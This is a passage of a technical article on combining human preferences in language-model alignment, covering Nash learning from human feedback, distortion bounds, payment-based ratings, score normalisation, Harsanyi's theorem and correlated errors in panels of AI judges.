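A developer who wants to serve both sides might do better to show users several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a system offering k answers, from which the user picks the best, can win k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any system that offers one, or 75% with three answers. Drawing extra answers from the lottery doesn't achieve this, because when there is a Condorcet winner every draw gives the same answer.

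### A game between policies

A prompt has too many possible answers to list them all and solve for the lottery, so Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, approximates it by training. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

The developer first builds the preference model, for instance by asking a language model which of two answers is better and then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. The players in the game are now whole policies. One policy's score against another is the probability that raters prefer its answer, averaged over prompts. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case score:

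π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′).

Any policy scores exactly one half against itself, so π* scores at least one half against every rival. For a single prompt, π* is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this still holds when some raters are indifferent, provided that they choose at random. Indifferent raters who habitually pick the first answer would break this condition, so developers need to vary the order.

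As in RLHF, a penalty limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model μ:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies to each player's own drift from the starting model, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. If the starting model writes the three answers in the cycle equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy writes A about 24% of the time, B 48% and C 28%. As τ shrinks, these figures approach 33%, 50% and 17%.

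The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy competes against itself and makes its winning answers more likely. Starting from equal shares, A wins 43% of its comparisons and B and C win 53% each, so A becomes rarer. B then meets C more often and becomes the most common answer. But once B is common, A wins more often and recovers, which helps C. Without safeguards, the policy can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. The average of all its past versions does converge, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of space.

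Munos and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Each step sets

new π(y) ∝ blend(y) × exp(η P(y beats blend)),

where η is the step size. They prove that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, and that after T steps its KL distance from it is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). In a language model, the policy writes one answer and the opponent writes another. Apart from the penalty, an update makes the first answer more likely if the preference model gives it more than a 50% chance of winning, and less likely otherwise. The proof covers policies that can set each answer's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

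### Results from training

The clearest demonstration is a toy problem in *Jackpot!*, which trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons in each test. In a population with the same preferences as the five raters (blue for A, red for B and green for C), the model trained with RLHF almost always said red, while the model trained with a self-play method almost always said blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the list, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still said blue. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, which had no more support than the others. These results all match the theory, so the experiment shows that training can achieve what the theory predicts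 in a very small case.

Results on ordinary prompts are harder to interpret. Munos and colleagues first tested their method on summarising text, and an AI judge preferred one version of it to an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. But they warned that the two methods relied on different learned models and that they had not set out to show that either was better.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's independent 2024 test of a later method, Direct Nash Optimization. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's replies to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusting for length. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without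 a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

| Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about whether dropping the score helped. In the practical version of the method, GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 6, and answers with clearly different ratings are paired for training with the DPO loss. The method therefore starts from scores and ends with a loss derived from Bradley–Terry, and Tsai and colleagues say it does not inherit the theory's guarantees. GPT-4o also supplied model answers for training and judged the results. Leaving out its answers was one of three changes that each lowered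 performance by between 6 and 10 points in separate runs. When a larger open model rated the answers instead, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%, so the gains do not depend entirely on using the same model as rater and judge. Replies also grew longer, with Mistral's average rising from 1,375 characters to 7,506. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

Tsai and colleagues also quote two earlier results on the same benchmark. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with INPO, a Nash method that used a real pairwise preference model, scored 42.6%. A different version trained with SimPO, which assumes one reward per answer, scored 44.7%. The starting models differed, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no sign that the pairwise method has a large advantage.

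Another practical objection is that pairwise methods need more computation. A reward model scores each answer once, whereas a pairwise method has to compare answers with each other. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) computes a lottery for each prompt from N sampled answers, and the number of comparisons grows with N². Self-play during training needs less computation because one comparison is enough for an update, but the developer still has to generate an opponent's answer each time. A company whose raters seldom produce cycles may decide that the extra computation isn't worthwhile.

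### How much average utility a method can lose

The most precise argument for Nash learning concerns average utility, which the voting conditions above ignore. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. A user who compares x with y chooses x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each user separately. Here the constant β describes how reliably users' choices follow their own utilities, not how strongly training changes the model. At β = 1, a user comparing a perfect answer with a worthless one picks the worthless one 27% of the time. At β = 5, this falls to about 0.7%.

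The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case, meaning for the users' utilities that make this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 2.5 delivers at least 40% of the best achievable average utility, whatever the users' utilities are.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

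(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5, and it grows roughly as β/2 after that. When users supply several comparisons each, the bound still applies to any method that seldom picks an answer that loses to all the others, which includes RLHF and Nash learning.

A numerical version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5 and there are many answers. For 2.47% of users, one special answer has a utility of 1 and the rest have a utility of 0. For everyone else, the special answer has a utility of 0 and each of the others has a utility of 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer over another, while the large group chooses against it only 51.2% of the time because it hardly cares. The two effects cancel, and every pair of answers splits 50–50, so no method can identify the special answer from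 these comparisons, and any method will almost certainly pick another. Yet the special answer's average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the others' average of about 0.0098. The comparisons don't reflect this advantage because a utility difference of 1 is a hundred times larger than one of 0.01 but moves a user's choice probability only about forty times as far from one half.

Nash learning matches this lower bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues also show that, at β = 5,

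P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 U(x) − 0.493 U(y),

where U is average utility. Putting the Nash policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y makes the left-hand side at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.5, times the Nash policy's. The guarantee holds whichever pairs users compare, provided every pair has some chance of being compared, and for any starting model and any limit on drift. With a limit, the benchmark is the best policy that stays within it.

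The known guarantees for RLHF are worse than those for Nash learning. Without a limit on drift, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and the proof must use an inequality of this kind twice, which squares the bound, giving 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers' choices of which pairs to compare are correlated, the distortion has no upper bound.

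The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers in the data and those the policy can write. Suppose β is 5 again, and 97.5% of users give answer Z a utility of 1, X 0.2 and Y 0. The other 2.5% value only Y, at 1. Y beats Z 3.1% of the time and X beats Z 3.0% of the time, because the smaller group strongly prefers Y. If nearly all the comparisons are against Z, Y gets a higher reward than X. Suppose also that the starting model almost never writes Z, and that the limit on drift keeps Z rare but lets the policy choose freely between X and Y. RLHF then chooses Y, which has an average utility of 0.025, over X, which has 0.195. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between X and Y, which X wins 71% of the time.

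Many developers avoid this mismatch by drawing their pairs from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues say the distortion of RLHF in that case remains an open question. The exponential bound is therefore a good reason to be careful with old or borrowed comparison data, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF loses most of its users' utility.

Worst cases may also be rare. The first example required every pair of answers to split raters exactly evenly, and there is no reason to expect that in real populations. When the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, RLHF without a limit on drift and Nash learning choose the same answer. The practical gain from Nash learning therefore depends partly on how often raters' preferences form cycles and how often the Borda and Condorcet winners differ.

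### Majorities, minorities and groups

A good average can coexist with poor results for a minority, and even the guarantee about the average depends on an assumption about how raters choose. In the college advice example, 80% of users gained 1 point if the chatbot left out the Pell Grant and 20% lost 10. After dividing by ten to fit the scale, mentioning the grant has an average utility of 0.2 and omitting it 0.08. At β = 5, the wealthier users care so little that they choose the omission only 62% of the time. The omission gets 49.9% of the overall vote, so a chatbot trained with Nash learning mentions the grant. At β = 10, the wealthier users choose the omission 73% of the time. It then wins with 58% of the vote, and the chatbot never mentions the grant.

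The minority does better at β = 5 because the majority chooses inconsistently when little is at stake for it. If people choose consistently even then, as someone who would rather not read about a grant may well do, β is in effect infinite and the guarantee is worthless. Measuring the strength of preferences directly would avoid relying on this inconsistency.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep the comparisons but let the policy treat users differently. Before training, the developer names groups of users, which may overlap. Their algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy whose probabilities depend on which groups a user belongs to. The policy's distortion approaches the same bound, about 2.5 at β = 5, for every group at once. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all of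 a group's members share a favourite answer that the limit on drift allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Solving a separate game for each group doesn't work when groups overlap. A retired nurse, for example, may belong to groups defined by age, occupation and education, but can receive only one reply at a time. Treating every combination of groups separately could require over a thousand games for ten groups, each with little data. GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of that user's groups, collects one comparison and updates all of them. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

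Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings as utilities and showing the algorithm only one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different kinds of reader. The distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice.

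Both main tests used short, fixed lists of options and comparisons without errors. The worst-case bound is infinite for such comparisons, so the losses were far smaller than the theory allows. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after some exposure to the data. To use GLHF in a chatbot, a developer would have to know which groups each user belongs to. Students who need the Pell Grant would benefit only if someone had named them as a group, or if a named group happened to contain most of them.

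## The view that raters should give scores

Supporters of scalar scores would ask raters how much better an answer is, rather than infer it from how consistently they choose it. A pairwise comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, so an answer that wins by fixing a spelling mistake counts the same as one that wins by correcting a dangerous drug dose.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. On the first, model A corrects a serious medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer. On the other two, model B has slightly better wording, worth 0.2 units each time. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, although model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

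This matters more because training usually can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but on 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it began. Training therefore improves some answers at the expense of others, and comparisons contain no information about which ones matter.

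### What comparisons cannot identify

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the developer's preferred model using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. Model 1 gives better advice about a drug dose, and model 2 writes a better wedding toast. A hospital and a greetings-card company would agree on both comparisons, but the hospital would want model 1 and the company model 2. Because their data are identical, any method must choose the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help if the hospital and the company also agree on those.

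The theorem is about one developer's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that they are not aggregating preferences across people. Unlike Arrow's theorem, which concerns conflicts between raters, it would apply even to a single rater who never made a mistake.

It also leaves room for other kinds of comparison. A developer could ask, "Would you rather have the better dose or the better toast?" Questions about gambles can measure strength of preference too, as the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Suppose someone can improve A to A′ or B to B′, and prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between A and B′. If they rank gambles by average utility, then

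½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(A) + ½U(B′), so U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B).

The improvement from A to A′ is therefore worth more to them. So the theorem is an objection to the comparisons developers usually collect, not to every question with two possible answers.

The share of raters who prefer an answer does not reliably show how much better it is, though a defender of the Bradley–Terry model might argue that it does. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to a misspelling and a safe dose to a dangerous one, so the model assigns similar reward gaps to both, even though the dose matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to estimate a share.

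### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to ask raters for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money has a convenient property as a scale, since $5 is five times $1. On a five-point rating scale, nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If a rater would pay w to replace answer y with answer y′ on prompt x, the reward model minimises

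loss = Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)², summed over all the judged pairs.

Suppose all the rewards start equal, and a rater would pay $0.10 for the spelling correction and $20 for the correct dose. The Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of −0.5 with respect to the reward gap for both comparisons, so both push the rewards apart equally hard. The slope of the squared-error loss is −2 times the dollar amount, or −0.2 for the spelling and −40 for the dose. The dose comparison therefore pushes 200 times as hard, and the two gaps settle at 0.1 and 20. The drawback is that a typing error can also have a large effect, since entering $2,000 instead of $20 makes the initial slope 100 times as steep.

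Whitfill and Slocum collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of answers from five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. Only one rater judged each pair used for training, so these data can't show how several people's valuations of the same pair should be combined. On a small separate set that several raters judged, agreement was about 67%. The raters reported informally that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing an answer.

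Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the squared-error loss. The new version predicted held-out payment answers with 56% lower squared error, which suggests the amounts contain information that comparisons lack. However, the test favours the new version because only that version was trained on payment answers.

A small experiment tested the choice between whole models more directly. The two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the method based on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for comparisons. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when a rater is indifferent.)

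The researchers also used each method to train a full chatbot based on Mistral 7B. An AI model sorted the held-out pairs by whether the better answer was better mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | Comparisons only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
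| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The pattern fits the argument, since the method does worse on style and better on the differences raters would pay for. The evidence for a large practical benefit is weaker. Both models performed close to chance on the held-out pairs and lost more than nine in ten Arena-Hard contests. The result also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the method based on amounts led by 65% to 50% on the held-out pairs, but with a stronger one both scored 34%.

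In a larger simulation, a reward model supplied the preference strengths, and training on them produced a 50% higher average reward than training on comparisons. This is a best case because the simulated strengths contained no human error.

Developers can also collect some information about strength of preference without mentioning money by asking raters to grade how much better one response is, as Meta did for Llama 2. Two-way labels also discard ties, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on graded judgements and learns from the data how the grades correspond to reward gaps, whereas earlier methods set margins by hand. Its method did as well as the earlier ones or better on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. But the top grade can cover a wide range of strengths, since a rater may mark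 both a clearer explanation and a life-saving correction as "much better".

### Comparing scores between people

When raters differ in their values, a developer needs a way to compare one rater's scores with another's. Sen showed that without one, Arrow's theorem still applies. If we can compare the gaps between one rater's scores, but can't compare scores from different raters, we can multiply all of a rater's scores by a positive number or add a constant to them without changing any meaningful information.

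Sen's result holds because a pair of scores then contains no information except their order. If a rater gives A an 8 and B a 7, multiplying by nine and subtracting 62 turns these scores into 10 and 1. We can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. Arrow's independence condition, restated for scores, requires a rule to rank A and B using only their scores. The ranking can therefore depend only on which answer each rater scored higher, or whether the scores were equal, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

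Different rules for combining scores need different kinds of comparability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Adding scores requires that a one-point gain mean the same for every rater. Choosing the answer that is best for its worst-off rater requires comparing levels instead, such as whether one rater's 3 is worse than another's 4. In Harsanyi's everyday example of comparing gains, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert might give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, without asking which friend has the happier life.

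Adding scores doesn't require raters to be equally generous, as long as each rater scores all the answers being compared. If a lenient rater scores only A and a strict one scores only B, A may come out ahead just because its rater was lenient. Having raters score the gap between two answers avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the size of each rater's unit.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of someone's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which model that person prefers. The theorem is correct for one person, but it doesn't justify rescaling each person's rewards before adding them together. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards doesn't change that person's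 best policy but can change which policy has the highest total. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore also determines how much influence each rater has.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to offer a principled reason for adding utilities. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

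1. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which imply that it orders lotteries by their average utility.
2. Each person's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. A lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone.

If all three hold, the overall utility of an outcome x must have the form

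U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ is person i's utility, and the weights w are positive and don't depend on x.

The third condition implies that if two lotteries are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Overall utility therefore depends only on individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and its overall utility must also be the average of the two overall utilities. A function that always preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

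According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that AI systems should follow people's combined preferences. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of people's utilities, and it doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utility is measured in the same unit, and each person's choices between lotteries don't provide a common unit.

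The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose two friends bet on tomorrow's weather because each expects to win. Both prefer to bet, so the bet is better by the third condition. But if we use a single set of probabilities and weight their winnings equally, the bet has no overall benefit, because it only moves money from one friend to the other. Raters can similarly disagree about what would happen if someone followed a chatbot's advice.

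Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utility derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. A cautious person may turn down a gamble because they dislike risk, even if winning would benefit them greatly. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the concept of well-being was never precise enough to imply a different scale, so using lottery choices to make it precise is legitimate.

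Ratings from 1 to 10 are further from meeting the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, because raters don't derive them from choices between lotteries. The ratings also may not measure the rater's own well-being. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that raters often judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness. The theorem therefore doesn't justify averaging these scores, though the average may still be useful.

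### Three raters on a ten-point scale

Suppose three raters score two answers from 1 to 10. A developer can average the raw scores or first rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, using

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 |
| B, raw score | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
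| A, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

B has the higher raw average, but A has the higher rescaled average. Both methods add weighted gaps and differ only in how much weight rater 3 gets. If raters 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, B wins whenever rater 3's weight exceeds one third. Rater 3 may have noticed a dangerous mistake in A, which would justify a gap of six points. Or raters 1 and 2 may care just as much but rarely score an answer below 7. We can't tell from these six scores which explanation is right.

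When raters score only two answers, rescaling gives each rater's preferred answer a 1 and the other a 0. This discards the strength of the preference and reduces the scores to a majority vote, so cycles can return. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that any method that rescales scores separately for each decision, based on a statistic such as the range, can produce cycles. Such methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone.

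Rescaling can also make the ranking of two answers depend on what other answers are rated. Suppose the three raters also see a terrible answer, C, and all give it a 1. Their ranges now run from 1 to 8, and the rescaled averages become 0.71 for A and 0.90 for B. B overtakes A although nobody has changed their score for either. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which adding raw scores satisfies.

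A better option is to rescale each rater's scores by the range that rater has used across many prompts. If raters 1 and 2 nearly always give scores between 7 and 9, their one-point gaps each become 0.5. If rater 3 uses the whole scale from 1 to 10, the six-point gap becomes 0.67. A then wins by a total of 1.0 to 0.67. If all three normally use the whole scale, each one-point gap becomes only 0.11, and B wins. This method can distinguish a cautious scorer from someone with a mild preference, provided the raters have seen similar prompts. Otherwise, a rater may have a narrow range because they have mostly seen answers with trivial differences.

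### What equal influence assumes

The range depends only on a rater's highest and lowest scores. Suppose one rater gives only 1s and 10s, while another usually gives 5s and 6s but has given a 1 and a 10 once each. Their ranges are the same, so rescaling by range leaves the first rater's usual gap nine times as large as the second's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* therefore argues for equalising the variance, a measure of how widely all the scores are spread. The paper mainly discusses uncertainty between moral theories, but it treats comparisons between people as a parallel problem.

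Its argument for equal variance starts from a "principle of equal say", which holds that nobody should have more influence merely because of the scale they use. This can be a claim about fairness, even if some people do have stronger preferences. Equal variance would stop one rater with extreme views from deciding everything, but it would also reduce the influence of someone who has more at stake across most of the questions a chatbot answers.

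A related problem is that rescaling scores to a common range treats everyone's favourite answer as equally valuable to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a modest person who is content with cheap food should count as no better satisfied than someone content only with caviar. Rescaling implies that they should, which is a moral judgement as well as a technical choice.

*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that differences in scale average out in a large population if they are unrelated to what people prefer. In one example with 600,000 voters, there is at least a 99% chance that the chosen option's average utility falls short of the best possible by no more than about 1% of the full utility range. This bound is conservative, so smaller groups may often do well. But the differences would be related to preferences in the college advice example, where the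 students who need the Pell Grant prefer a different answer and also have more at stake.

### Exaggeration

Scores also give raters more ways to influence the result. In the ten-point example, rater 1 could submit a 10 for A and a 1 for B instead of an 8 and a 7. A's total would rise to 20 and B's would fall to 16, so A would win. If the other two raters exaggerated as well, A would win by 21 to 12. When every rater gives extreme scores, averaging produces the same winner as a majority vote.

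Rescaling each rater's scores to a common range limits exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Pivato cites a 2013 result by Núñez and Laslier that a strategic voter's best response under this system is to give every option either a 0 or a 1. If all voters do this, the system becomes approval voting, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not and the option with the most approvals wins.

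The median score protects better against misreporting. Answer A has a median of 8 and B a median of 7, and rater 3 can't change the order by giving A less than 2 or B more than 8. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rater who wants each answer's collective grade to be close to their own has no reason to misreport. A rater who cares only about which answer wins may still have a reason to. The median also ignores most of the information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If rater 3 gave A a 7 instead of a 2, A's median would still be 8.

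### Hypothetical payments and unequal wealth

Stated payments have no upper limit, so exaggeration could be worse than on a ten-point scale. Whitfill and Slocum paid their raters by the hour, with a bonus for agreeing with one another. The bonus may discourage inflated amounts, but it also discourages honest reports from a rater with unusual values. They suggest future work could give raters a fixed budget to divide among improvements. A rater who spent more on style would have less left for medical corrections.

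Raters in the study did not pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier experiments as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are usually not very different. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the error if raters overstate every amount by the same factor, but not if the error depends on the subject. A rater might say they would pay $50 for safer medical advice because that seems the responsible answer, but understate how much they would pay for a more pleasant writing style. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, so they had to imagine needing the answers.

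Differences in wealth create another problem, even if every payment is real and honest. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar always has the same value. That may be reasonable for one developer, but a dollar is usually worth more to someone who has little money. In the college advice example, suppose the wealthier 80% would pay $20 for each point and the poorer 20% only $2. The first group gains 1 point from omitting the grant and the second loses 10, so each student would pay $20 to get their preferred answer. Averaged over all students, that comes to $16 for omitting the grant and $4 for mentioning it, so payments produce the same result as a majority vote.

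Dividing by each student's usual spread of payments could correct this. If both groups typically care about one-point differences, the richer students usually pay $20 and the poorer students $2, so the rescaled gaps become 1 and 10. Mentioning the grant then wins by an average of 2 to 0.8. But if the poorer students also have ten times as much at stake on most other questions, they usually pay $20 as well, so the rescaled gaps are equal and omitting the grant wins again.

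## Do raters make independent mistakes?

The case for large panels depends on raters' mistakes being at least partly independent. In the earlier table, nine independent raters who were each right 68% of the time produced a correct majority 87% of the time. If all nine made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 68% of the time, no better than a single rater. Real panels fall between these extremes, and recent measurements show that panels of AI judges are closer to making identical mistakes than independent ones.

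### The effective number of votes

The correlation φ measures how much two raters' mistakes overlap. Each rater gets a 1 for every item they get wrong and a 0 for every item they get right, and φ is the correlation between the two sets of marks. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. If two raters are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when their mistakes are independent and on 17% when φ = 0.391.

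Averaging k independent marks divides their variance by k. If the marks are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is now the mean correlation over all pairs of raters. The panel is then only as informative as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which here is just under 2.6.

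| Raters | Effective votes at φ = 0.1 | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 7.80 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.56 |

The effective number of votes measures redundancy rather than accuracy. Nine raters who answer by tossing coins have nine effective votes, but their majority verdict is no better than chance. The number also doesn't determine how often a majority is right, because that depends on how often five or more of the nine are wrong about the same item.

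### Nine judges from seven families

The 0.391 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, which specifies the better answer in each pair.

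Kohli also simulated how well the same judges would do if they voted independently. The simulation kept each judge's habits, such as mistaking one label for another, and accounted for some items being harder for everyone.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
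| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On MNLI, the judges were right about 68% of the time on average, and the panel reached only 72%. If the judges made independent mistakes, the panel's predicted accuracy would be higher than the 87% calculated earlier for two options, because MNLI has three labels and the mistakes would often split between the two wrong ones. The best single judge did better than the panel on the other three tests, but a developer would need the correct answers to some questions to identify that judge.

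Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Every judge disagreed with the most common human label on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

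Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Better weighting recovered little of the shortfall. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11%. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of other judges, recovered 21% on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

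### How human panels compare

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people, by drawing ten of the hundred labels available for each item. The estimates were 5.8 for MNLI, 4.8 for SNLI and 4.0 for AlphaNLI. These imply a φ of about 0.08 to 0.16, less than half the φ for the models.

The comparison favours people in two ways. Because the most common human label counts as correct, a mistake that most people make isn't counted as a mistake. And because the ten labels were random draws rather than the work of ten identifiable people, the estimate can't detect a quirk that some raters show across items. The human figures are therefore probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

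### Beyond fixed labels

Three of Kohli's four tests were classification tasks with a fixed list of labels, which is very different from judging an essay or advice about a father with dementia. The fourth, RewardBench, is closer because its judges compare whole answers, and its panel had the fewest effective votes of the four.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one specialised judging model made on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. This is some evidence that judges share errors on longer answers too, although this test still had correct verdicts to compare theirs with.

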